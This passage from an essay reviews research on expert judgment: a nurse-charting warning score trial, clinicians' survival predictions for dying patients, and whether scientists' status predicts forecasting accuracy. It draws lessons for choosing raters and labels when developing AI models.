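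Patients whose teams saw the score had a hazard ratio for death of 0.644 (confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), meaning their risk of dying at any given moment in hospital was about 36% lower. Their hazard ratio for an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426), a rise of about a quarter. They also had slightly less sepsis. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

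Together, more transfers and fewer deaths suggest that doctors acted sooner. The icon showed nurses' concern to people with the authority to order treatment. The nurses themselves did not learn much from the score, since their concern had produced it. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti on "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". At the Mayo Clinic, providers had come to the bedside less than half the time even when nurses were most worried, so nurses may well have had useful knowledge that doctors weren't acting on.

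The absolute benefit is smaller than 36% might suggest. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. This may slightly overstate the benefit because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the other group had nine, which would raise the usual-care death rate regardless of the score's effect. The hazard ratio accounts for time in intensive care, and applying it to the usual-care rate gives one death avoided for roughly every 300 patients.

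How the researchers counted deaths matters more. A death counted only if it was the patient's first bad event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later did not count as a death. Because the score led to more transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them. At the usual-care rate, the group with the score would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 505 transfers (58 more) and 181 deaths (133 fewer). Even if all 58 extra patients had died later, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. The rest of the difference could still be partly an artefact of the counting if doctors who saw the score transferred sicker patients than other doctors did.

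The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event occurred. This removes many expected deaths and so reduces the problem that withdrawal of treatment caused in intensive care research. But a red icon could prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with the family, and a patient who then died would drop out of the analysis. Counting everyone who died in hospital, regardless of what happened beforehand, would avoid both problems.

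*Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and the researchers issued a correction in 2026. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report the corrected length-of-stay ratio of 0.96, meaning stays were only about 4% shorter. They still describe the trial as finding more transfers and a lower risk of death.

### Results from other warning systems

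A coloured icon that cuts deaths by a third would be remarkable, so its effect should be compared with those of other warning systems. Yin and colleagues found 28 randomized trials of hospital surveillance outside intensive care. They combined the most comparable ones in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments through a common alternative, here standard care. The figures for deaths come from six trials with 13,716 observations, and those for transfers from six with 13,441. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer events than with standard care.

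| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

None of the three types clearly reduced deaths or changed the number of transfers, and Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low. The intervals are too wide to support or contradict the CONCERN result. For predictive models, the type most similar to CONCERN, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of more than a third to a doubling. These figures leave out CONCERN because its trial mixed wards with intensive care units and reported hazard ratios, which Yin and colleagues did not treat as equivalent to odds ratios. The CONCERN trial covered more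 than four times as many hospital stays as all the trials behind the figures for deaths combined, so there is still little other trial evidence to compare it with.

Clinicians' judgment can bias this kind of experiment. In one of the other trials, of a predictive display called CoMET, staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds where the display was on, so the patients with the display were no longer comparable with those without it.

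The CONCERN trial compared the score with no score, not with an equally visible warning based on vital signs, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' knowledge and how much from having a prominent alert of any kind. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reported that mortality among high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with the Epic index, which sent alerts to rapid response teams. If the alerts caused that drop, a warning can save lives without using nurses' charting patterns. A trial that gave one group a score built from charting patterns and the other a score built from vital signs would show how much the nurses contribute.

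### Combining nurses' signals with other data

Prediction studies can at least show whether nurses' behaviour contains information that vital signs lack. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) used records of 63,285 intensive care stays from a database covering 208 American hospitals. About 5% of the patients died or had a cardiac arrest. The researchers tried to predict these events 12 hours ahead from MEWS, from the number of entries nurses had made in the previous 24 hours, or from both.

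They measured success mainly by the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of events that the alarms catch):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high.

| Data used | F-measure | Precision | Recall | C statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS alone | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
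| Nurses' charting alone | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The combined model did best, but none of the three is good enough to rely on. Even that model missed 72% of the events, and about three out of four of its alarms were false.

The comparison also favours the combined model over MEWS, because Wan and colleagues used MEWS as a fixed rule that sounds an alarm above a set score but fitted the other two models to the data. Some of the gain from 0.16 to 0.25 may therefore come from the fitting rather than the nurses. The gain from 0.19 to 0.25 is a fairer comparison because both models were fitted, but it shows what vital signs add to nurses' charting rather than the reverse. MEWS is also a simple score, and the charting might add less to a better clinical model.

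The counts also don't measure nurses' worry alone, because a doctor who orders hourly checks increases the number of entries too. CONCERN is meant to address this by looking for entries beyond the normal routine, but Wan and colleagues couldn't do the same because the database had no clock times.

The pager study gives clearer evidence that clinicians' concern adds predictive information. For predictions 12 hours ahead, Arvelo and colleagues obtained a C statistic of 0.72 from the messages alone, 0.77 from the Epic index alone and 0.80 from both. The two sets of predictions were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3, so each source identified some patients that the other missed. At a similar rate of false alarms, the combination detected 27% of events in the six hours before they happened, compared with 18% for the Epic index alone.

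None of these studies separates nurses from doctors, but *Using nursing notes to improve clinical outcome prediction in intensive care patients* (Huang, Gray and colleagues, 2021) compares what each group wrote. The researchers trained models on notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2012 to predict which patients would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for a week or more. The C statistic was 0.826 with nurses' notes, 0.796 with physicians' notes and 0.839 with both.

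This reverses the usual order in intensive care, where doctors' own predictions were mostly a little better than nurses'. The outcomes differ, since a long stay counted here as well as death, and this was only one hospital. But both results can be true, because a person making a prediction has to notice the relevant facts and weigh them, while people only have to record the facts for a model that has learned from outcomes how to weigh them. Nurses may record more of those facts, while doctors may be better at weighing them or may know test results that nurses haven't seen. *Predicting Postoperative Hospital Stays Using Nursing Narratives and the Reverse Time Attention* offers a similar explanation, that nurses describe the patient's current state fairly freely while physicians summarize the main problems.

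If that explanation is right, nurses' descriptions of patients may be the most useful thing they can offer. A developer could collect these, rather than only a verdict on each case, and train a model to learn from outcomes how much each detail matters. The physicians' notes would still be worth including, although in the Boston data they raised the C statistic by only 0.013 once the model had the nurses' notes.

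## Doctors who know their dying patients well

Ward nurses usually know a patient for a few days. A family doctor or cancer specialist may have known a dying patient for years, so end-of-life care is a good place to study how longer contact affects judgment.

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed patients who entered five hospice programmes in Chicago over 130 days in 1996. As each patient entered, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked for a best guess at how long the patient would live. The doctor gave the guess to the researchers, not to the patient, and so had no reason to soften it. The analysis covers 468 patients and 343 doctors.

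*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) reports that half of the patients died within 24 days, while the doctors' median prediction was 77 days. Christakis and Lamont called a prediction accurate if the patient lived 0.67 to 1.33 times as long as predicted, so a patient predicted to live 90 days had to live about 60 to 120. Only 20% of predictions met that standard; 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. Even when the researchers accepted any prediction from half to double the actual survival, only 34% were accurate.

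On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. The researchers divided each patient's predicted survival by the actual survival and averaged the results, which gives a lot of weight to people who died very soon. If one patient is predicted to live 30 days and lives 3, and another is predicted to live 50 days and lives 100, the ratios are 10 and 0.5. Their average is 5.25, although the second error is larger in days. In Chicago, predictions averaged about eight times actual survival for patients who died within 30 days and 0.7 times for those who lived more than 180. Zhong and Lynn, in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, had already objected to such measures because a family may not care much whether a patient lives for two days or four. But the Chicago doctors were also too optimistic when the error is counted in days. Of their patients,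 46% died at least a month before the predicted date, and only 13% outlived it by a month or more.

The errors included a good deal of noise as well as shared bias. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the predictions were a poor guide to which patients would live longer. Colin Murray Parkes, who had studied the same problem in the 1970s, wrote in a commentary published with the study that dividing every prediction by two would have made the predictions only slightly more accurate.

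### Long acquaintance, recent contact and experience

Doctors who knew their patients better made worse predictions. For each extra year a doctor had known the patient, the odds that a prediction was too pessimistic rather than accurate rose by 12% (confidence interval 2% to 22%). If that effect compounds, ten extra years would triple the odds. Recent contact was also associated with excessive pessimism. Each extra day since the doctor had last examined the patient lowered those odds by 3% (1% to 6%), or by about a third over two weeks. Doctors who made accurate predictions had last seen the patient 19.5 days earlier on average, compared with 13.8 days for those who were too optimistic and 7.5 for those who were too pessimistic.

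The most experienced quarter of doctors were the most accurate. Their odds of being too optimistic rather than accurate were 63% lower than other doctors' (odds ratio 0.37, interval 0.19 to 0.74), and their odds of being too pessimistic were 78% lower (0.22, 0.08 to 0.61). Effects of that size would make them roughly twice as likely as the others to be accurate.

The advantage of experience gives only doubtful support to status, since board certification, the formal credential of an American specialist, made no important difference. The number of similar patients a doctor had seen in the past year made no important difference either, though one would expect it to matter if experienced doctors had learned from frequent feedback. The advantage of experience also appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, and the same seems to be true of the effect of long acquaintance.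 They tested 15 characteristics against two kinds of error, so chance alone could easily produce a significant result or two, and I would not trust any of these effects without a second study.

 

These doctors also got little feedback on how accurate their predictions were, even though they had known their patients for a long time. Christakis complained that physicians often avoid making prognoses, and a doctor who never commits to a prediction can't check it against what happened.

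### Whether attachment explains the errors

UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000) quotes Christakis's explanation that physicians "do not want to believe that a patient they know well" will do poorly. Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, recognized this in herself. She had been treating a woman in her sixties for advanced breast cancer when the woman came into hospital with a bleeding stomach. Smith was optimistic that the bleeding would stop and didn't want to frighten her, so she didn't bring up resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and staff put her on a ventilator in intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry. The next day he and Smith agreed to give no further treatment to prevent her death.

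Attachment of this kind should make doctors too optimistic, but Christakis and Lamont spell out the effects of long acquaintance and recent contact only for predictions that were too pessimistic. They also write that longer acquaintance made errors in general more likely. Attachment might make some doctors fearful and others hopeful, but these effects would partly cancel out across a group, so they would not explain why the doctors as a whole were so optimistic.

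Doctors may also have long relationships with patients whose deaths are harder to predict. Someone with a chronic illness can see the same doctor for many years and come close to death several times before dying. In Chicago, predictions were too pessimistic for 27% of patients with conditions other than cancer and AIDS, compared with 13% of cancer patients. If doctors had known the first group longer, long acquaintance would appear to cause pessimism even if it had no effect. The researchers adjusted for diagnosis but report only three broad groups, and patients within each group could still differ. Recent examinations raise a similar problem. Doctors probably see patients more often in a crisis, and if a patient looks close to death and then rallies, the doctor's prediction will be too pessimistic.

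Doctors can also be optimistic without being attached to their patients. In *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Lamont and Christakis suggested three sources of optimism. Doctors may deny a painful truth, believe that their own patients get better care than average, or reason badly, for example by assuming that a patient who is still active cannot die within three months. Only denial depends much on how close the doctor is to the patient.

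Doctors at a clinic in Rotterdam were too optimistic, probably because they shared a belief about how long patients survive. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, collected the doctors' predictions for 191 patients within three weeks of the patients being told that their cancer was incurable. The doctors overestimated survival for 59% of them and were right for 18%. The median prediction was 20 weeks whether patients died sooner than expected, on time or later, and the correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.04. The doctors seem to have given nearly everyone the same figure. An earlier study had put mean survival at five months, or about 20 weeks, but half of these patients died within 12 weeks. Hoesseini and colleagues suggest that the older figure contributed to the optimism. They also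 mention long relationships with patients as a possible cause, but did not measure them.

Doctors can also be too pessimistic about their own patients. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 of their patients, who lived for a median of 7.6 months. The oncologists underestimated survival in 43.5% of cases and overestimated it in 23%. Attachment may well have misled Smith, but it does not reliably make doctors too optimistic.

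### Doctors, nurses and joint predictions

The Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS) compared survival estimates by doctors, nurses and patients in 18 English services providing palliative care (care aimed at comfort rather than cure) to people with advanced cancer. Gwilliam, Keeley and colleagues report in *Prognosticating in patients with advanced cancer* that a doctor and a nurse separately estimated whether each of 1,018 patients would live for days (under two weeks), weeks (two weeks to two months) or months (two months or more). If they disagreed, they discussed the case.

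| Who predicted | Correct | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 56.3% | 31.0% | 12.7% | 0.44 |
| Nurses | 55.2% | 33.8% | 11.0% | 0.41 |
| Doctor and nurse together | 57.5% | 31.1% | 11.4% | 0.46 |
| Patients | 52.1% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 0.14 |

On the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, the joint predictions were significantly better than the nurses' own (P = .007) but not significantly better than the doctors' (P = .28). Doctors and nurses did not differ significantly from each other. Even after discussion, the joint predictions were too optimistic about as often as the doctors' alone, as one would expect if doctors and nurses shared the same bias.

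The patients' predictions were the least accurate, even though nobody has more contact with an illness than the patient. Most of them expected to live for months, and predicting "months" for everyone would have been right 48% of the time. Only 290 patients offered a prediction, so they may not represent the rest.

Gwilliam and colleagues found no significant effect of how long a doctor or nurse had known the patient. This only weakly challenges the Chicago result, because very few of them had known the patient for more than three months, let alone years. The English data on recent contact point in the opposite direction from the Chicago result. Nurses who had assessed the patient within the past day had a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for those whose last assessment was up to three days before. When a patient has weeks to live, a nurse who has not visited for a few days may have missed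 a sharp decline. Experience made no significant difference for doctors or nurses, and White and colleagues found mixed results on experience in other studies.

The follow-up study, PiPS2, shows how much clinicians' apparent optimism can depend on how the question is asked. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) analysed predictions for 1,833 patients in England and Wales. When a doctor and nurse chose jointly between days, weeks and months, they were right 61.9% of the time, too optimistic 27% and too pessimistic 11%. But when each gave a probability that a patient would survive for 60 days, the doctors' average was 43.1% and the nurses' was 45.0%, and 43.2% of patients survived that long.

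Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 100 patients each have a 55% chance of living for two months. A doctor who knows this will say "months" for every patient, because that is the most likely answer. About 45 of the predictions will be too optimistic and none too pessimistic, even though the doctor judged the risk perfectly. Zhong and Lynn had seen similarly good averages in an American study of seriously ill hospital patients, in which 484 physicians gave probabilities of survival for 1,757 people with advanced cancer. The form of the question can hardly explain a median guess of 77 days when the median survival was 24, but it may explain some of the milder optimism in other studies.

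When doctors and nurses gave probabilities, doctors were slightly more accurate. Stone and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. Lower scores are better. A doctor who gives a patient an 80% chance of surviving scores 0.04 if the patient lives and 0.64 if the patient dies. For survival to 60 days, doctors scored 0.183 and nurses 0.201, whereas giving every patient the same 43% chance would have scored about 0.245. Doctors had a similarly small lead over nurses in intensive care.

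White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies, 17 of which compared groups of clinicians, and found that no profession was consistently more accurate at predicting survival. A few small studies suggest that nurses and care assistants are better at recognizing that death is very near, while doctors are better at predicting survival over months. A newer review, *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024), pooled 56 groups of patients whose clinicians had been asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died. The clinicians had said they would not be surprised in about 69% of the cases where the patient did die.

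### When a second opinion would help

Christakis and Lamont suggested getting a second opinion from a "disinterested" doctor, preferably an experienced one. No study described here compared involved and uninvolved doctors while holding everything else equal. The closest evidence comes from some studies in White and colleagues' review that compared general practitioners, who often know their patients for years, with hospital specialists. General practitioners were less accurate than oncologists in one study and slightly more accurate than hospital doctors in another.

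A second doctor can correct only the errors that the first doctor makes and the second does not. Someone with no tie to Smith's patient might have raised the question of resuscitation that afternoon, but a colleague at the Rotterdam clinic would probably have given the same 20-week estimate as everyone else. A second opinion therefore seems most useful when the first doctor has known the patient for a long time and a decision depends on the prognosis. The second doctor should examine the patient that day, since the PiPS nurses did worse without recent contact, and should give an estimate before hearing the first doctor's.

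Changing the question may provide some of the same detachment with fewer drawbacks. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists how long the longest-living 10%, 50% and 90% of patients similar to their own would survive. The estimates were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of the patients died sooner than the oncologists' estimate for the worst-off tenth. But these patients were newly referred, so the oncologists had had little time to grow attached, and the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of short acquaintance.

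Attachment to a patient plays no part in calculating a statistical score. In *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, a score based on clinical observations and blood tests correctly predicted whether patients would live for days, weeks or months in 61% of cases, the same as a doctor and nurse together.

Raters who mark written answers about strangers are unlikely to have this problem. It would arise if a developer trained a model on the survival estimates that doctors wrote in their own patients' records. The developer could instead use the dates of death as reference labels, or at least record how long each doctor had known the patient and check whether the errors varied with the length of the relationship.

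Knowing a patient for a long time may still help a doctor make other judgments about them. The general practitioners interviewed for *General practitioners’ relational familiarity with home-dwelling patients in the palliative phase* said that knowing patients and their families helped them anticipate needs and support decisions, especially when a patient wanted to die at home. A developer who followed Coyne's advice to split mixed tasks could ask the family doctor what the patient would want and someone less involved how long the patient has left.

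## Scientists' reputation and rank compared with their accuracy

A doctor's rank comes with longer training, different duties and the power to end treatment, so the hospital studies can't isolate the effect of standing. Scientists' standing is easier to study because researchers can count publications and citations, or ask colleagues whom they rate highly, and then set questions whose answers the scientists can't influence.

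### What colleagues' esteem predicts

For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology, and ranged from near-beginners to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well everyone in the room, including themselves, would answer test questions about the subject. The researchers measured each person's status as the average rating the others gave them.

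Participants then answered five to ten questions with known numerical answers, which the researchers drew from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. They saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences as a group and answered again in private.

People agreed closely about who would do well. The correlation between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. It was 0.68 and 0.85 in two workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard about a minute of introduction from each person. In every workshop, colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

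The researchers then correlated each person's status with the size of their errors, so a negative correlation means that higher-status people tended to be more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3. Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
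| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to accuracy. But nine of the twelve are negative, and the groups were small. A correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant with 25 people and about 0.55 with 13, so a modest benefit would usually not be significant in a single workshop. Pooling the six workshops, with larger ones weighted more, gives a correlation of about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after, both with a confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.01.

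A correlation of −0.19 would mean that, of two participants picked at random, the one with higher status was more accurate about 56% of the time. At −0.37, the figure would be 62%. The true link could be somewhat stronger than these correlations, because luck has a large effect on scores over five or ten questions. Status probably helps predict accuracy, but far less than the participants expected.

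Average accuracy improved substantially between the first and second answers in all six workshops. The researchers credit discussion, which let people clear up what a question meant and challenge each other's evidence. But participants had also seen everyone's first answers, and moving towards the middle of a group tends to reduce error even without discussion. In the frog workshop, the correlation moved from 0.19 to −0.47 because several of the most experienced people improved a great deal. They may have known more than their first answers showed.

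After discussion, each group's average answers were about as accurate as those of its most esteemed member, or more so. In the fifth workshop, that member was the second most accurate individual and slightly beat the average. The comparison favours the groups because it uses their answers from after the discussion but the esteemed members' answers from before it. Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but that person couldn't be identified from colleagues' ratings.

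### Professors, students and online workers forecasting an experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested many more people on a single set of questions. They first ran an experiment on what motivates people to work. Nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received a dollar. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 18 treatments, which differed in one paragraph of the instructions. In one treatment, they paid people an extra cent per 100 points. In another, they gave that cent to the Red Cross, and in a third, they promised to show people how they ranked against others.

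Forecasters saw the average score in three treatments: 1,521 with no bonus, 2,029 with a cent per 100 points and 2,175 with ten cents. They then forecast the average in the other 15. The forecasters included 208 academics, mostly from economics and psychology, as well as students and 762 workers from the same website who had not taken part in the experiment.

The table gives the average gap, in points, between forecast and result, and the rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when a forecaster puts the treatments in the right order and about 0 when the order is random. "Pooled" means the researchers averaged the whole group's forecasts first.

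| Forecasters | Error, individual | Error, pooled | Rank correlation, individual | Rank correlation, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Higher-ranked academics were not more accurate. Full professors' forecasts were about 16 points further from the truth than assistant professors', and associate professors' were about 24 points further. A tenfold increase in citations was associated with about ten more points of error. None of these differences was significant once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, so they do not show that eminence makes people less accurate. Eminent academics didn't finish the survey any faster than the others, which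 suggests they didn't rush it.

All of these academics had some standing, since the researchers recruited them mainly from lists of speakers and participants at specialist conferences. The result therefore concerns differences of rank among established academics, and doesn't show that an economist knows no more than a layperson about what motivates workers.

Contact with the website, topic or task did not improve forecasts either. About half of the academics had used the website in their own research, and they were no more accurate than the rest. Academics who had published on the topic of a particular treatment forecast that treatment no better than the others. The researchers also randomly assigned some of the online workers to do the key-pressing task before forecasting, while others did an unrelated task. The academics expected the first group to forecast noticeably better, but it didn't.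 Pressing keys for ten minutes shows a worker how tiring the task is, but it provides no outcome feedback, because the worker never learns how hard other people worked for other rewards.

Like the life scientists in the workshops, the academics shared a mistaken view of who would be accurate. They expected the 15 most cited among them to do better than average and PhD students to do worse, but the most cited did no better than average and the students matched them.

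### Why pooling helped

The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. On a typical treatment, 37% of academics beat the average, but they were different people each time, and hardly anyone did well throughout. Averaging just a few forecasts gave most of the benefit. The average of five randomly chosen academics had an error of 114 points, compared with 169 for one academic and 99 for twenty.

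DellaVigna and Pope explain this with a simple model, in which the error of forecaster i on treatment t has three parts:

error = bₜ + lᵢ + nᵢₜ.

Here b is the shared bias on that treatment, l is one person's tendency to forecast too high or too low on everything, and n is noise. If the researchers average N forecasters, and l and n average zero across people, the variance of the pooled error is

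Var(b) + [Var(l) + Var(n)] / N.

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows.

One treatment paid workers only a cent per 1,000 points. Psychologists have argued that such a tiny payment can discourage people, and the academics forecast an average score of 1,657. The workers averaged 1,883. The gap was the academics' largest pooled error, and nearly all of it was shared bias.

### Right about the order, wrong about the levels

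The online workers were far worse than the academics at forecasting scores, but individual workers ranked the treatments as well as individual academics did. The workers' forecasts were off by an average of 272 points. Random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 would have been off by only 225, even though the three results the workers had seen covered almost exactly that range. Their pooled ranking of the treatments was nearly perfect.

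Many online workers set their forecasts too low. A quarter of them forecast an overall average at least 200 points below the true one, which hardly any academics did. Guessing too low by the same amount on every treatment increases the error but doesn't change the order of the treatments.

Suppose two judges forecast three of the treatments, with the actual scores rounded to the nearest hundred.

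| Treatment | Actual score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| One cent per 100 points for charity | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,750 |
| Four cents per 100 points for the worker | 2,100 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Judge A's forecasts are all 300 points too low. Judge B's are off by 200, 150 and 100, an average of 150, so B looks twice as accurate. But A ranks all three treatments correctly, while B wrongly ranks the gift above the charity payment. Adding 300 to each of A's forecasts would make them perfect, but no single number added to all of B's would correct their order.

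The same should hold for people who rate AI answers, although DellaVigna and Pope did not study them. If a developer asks raters to choose the better of two answers, only the order matters, so a harsh or generous rater can do the job well. But harshness and generosity distort scores. If Judge A's numbers were marks and the pass mark were 1,700, the second item would fail when it ought to pass. If A marked some answers and a more generous rater marked others, the answers A marked would look worse than they were. The developer could correct for this by having both raters mark a few of the same answers, or by using seed questions.

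Some tasks require absolute judgments rather than comparisons. A rater may know that 150 mEq of bicarbonate is a safer first dose than 780 mEq without knowing whether 150 mEq is right. Comparisons also can't show whether the better of two answers is good enough to use.

Individuals in every group were poor at judging order. By a standard conversion, a rank correlation of 0.42 means ordering roughly 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The pooled correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 correspond to roughly 82% and 90%. A developer who wants reliable comparisons would therefore gain far more from asking several people about each pair than from replacing one online worker with one professor.

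The online workers' lead in the pooled ranking rests on only 15 treatments, so it deserves some caution. Their greater number doesn't fully explain the lead, since averages of 20 online workers reached 0.87 on average and averages of 20 academics reached 0.76. A possible explanation is that averaging helped the academics less, because when DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to the data, the academics had less noise than the students and online workers but more shared bias.

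The online workers also belonged to the population whose behaviour they were forecasting, which may have helped them. But the undergraduates, who had little or no experience of the website, reached a pooled correlation of 0.87, also higher than the academics'. The MBA students, who probably had more experience of bonuses at work, did worst.

### Finding the accurate forecasters

Rank and experience did not identify good forecasters, but a single test question did so fairly well. One of the 15 treatments paid four cents per 100 points. Forecasters already knew the results for one cent and ten cents, so they could work out a sensible answer for four. The actual result was 2,132 points. For every 100 points closer an academic came to that result, their forecasts for the other treatments were about 10 points closer on average, compared with 24 for students and 31 for online workers. Other treatments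 also worked as test questions, so the finding did not depend only on forecasters' ability to reason from pay rates.

DellaVigna and Pope combined this test with measures such as response time and confidence to pick the most promising fifth of each group. They checked the method on forecasters whose data they had not used to build it. The chosen online workers were individually almost as accurate as the academics, and their pooled error was 73 points, compared with about 95 for the academics. They found no comparable elite among the academics, who differed less in skill. Testing therefore seems most worthwhile when a pool of raters is large and varies widely in skill. Formal methods of weighting judges by test results rely on the same pattern.

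The test was much better at finding people who predicted the levels accurately than people who ranked the treatments correctly. Among students and online workers, being 100 points closer on the four-cent treatment was associated with a rank correlation only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. This is partly because people who did well on the test question had avoided guessing too low on everything. A developer who needs raters to compare answers should therefore test them on comparisons, since testing how accurately they score answers may select for the wrong skill.

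### When the experiment changed

DellaVigna and Pope (2019), in *Stability of Experimental Results*, repeated the experiment with changes. For each of ten comparisons between two versions of the experiment, they asked 55 academics, 33 PhD students and 109 online workers to predict the rank correlation between the treatments' order in one version and their order in the other. Some comparisons were between groups of people doing the original task, such as men and women. Others changed the task to typing up occupations from Second World War conscription cards, or changed how effort was measured.

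| Comparison | Academics' average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same experiment three years later | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Men and women | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| With and without a college degree | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Aged up to 30 and over 30 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| United States and India | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Key-pressing and typing up cards | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Cards typed in ten minutes and extra cards typed voluntarily | 0.61 | 0.27 |

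The academics greatly overestimated the effect of sex, education and age, even though DellaVigna and Pope had told them that the correlation would be about 0.95 if these made no difference. It would fall short of 1 because chance alone changes the order of treatments with similar results. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that selective publication may explain the error. Journals rarely publish a finding that men and women responded alike, so researchers who read widely see far too many differences. Scientists get plenty of feedback from the literature, but it may have misled them here.

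PhD students again did slightly better than academics, with an average error of 0.19 compared with 0.20, and online workers did slightly worse at 0.24. Averaging forecasts helped much less than in the first study. This time 42% of academics beat their group's average forecast, compared with 4% before. Their forecasts were less spread out, so there was less noise to remove, and nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction on sex, education and age.

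The follow-up also suggests that test questions have limits. Among the 35 people who made forecasts in both studies, those who were more accurate in 2015 were no more accurate in 2018. The group was small, and test questions had already worked least well for academics. Still, predicting how hard people will work is a different task from predicting how far an experiment's results will hold up, and skill at one may not carry over to the other, so seed questions should closely resemble the real task.

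### Domain experts and practised forecasters

Superforecasters are people whose many forecasts, on many subjects, have proved unusually accurate. They have had a lot of outcome feedback but often have no standing in the field they are asked about and little contact with it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast developments in areas such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers.

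On those questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups.

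Neither group forecast especially well in absolute terms. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. Four questions covered progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the experts had given a probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

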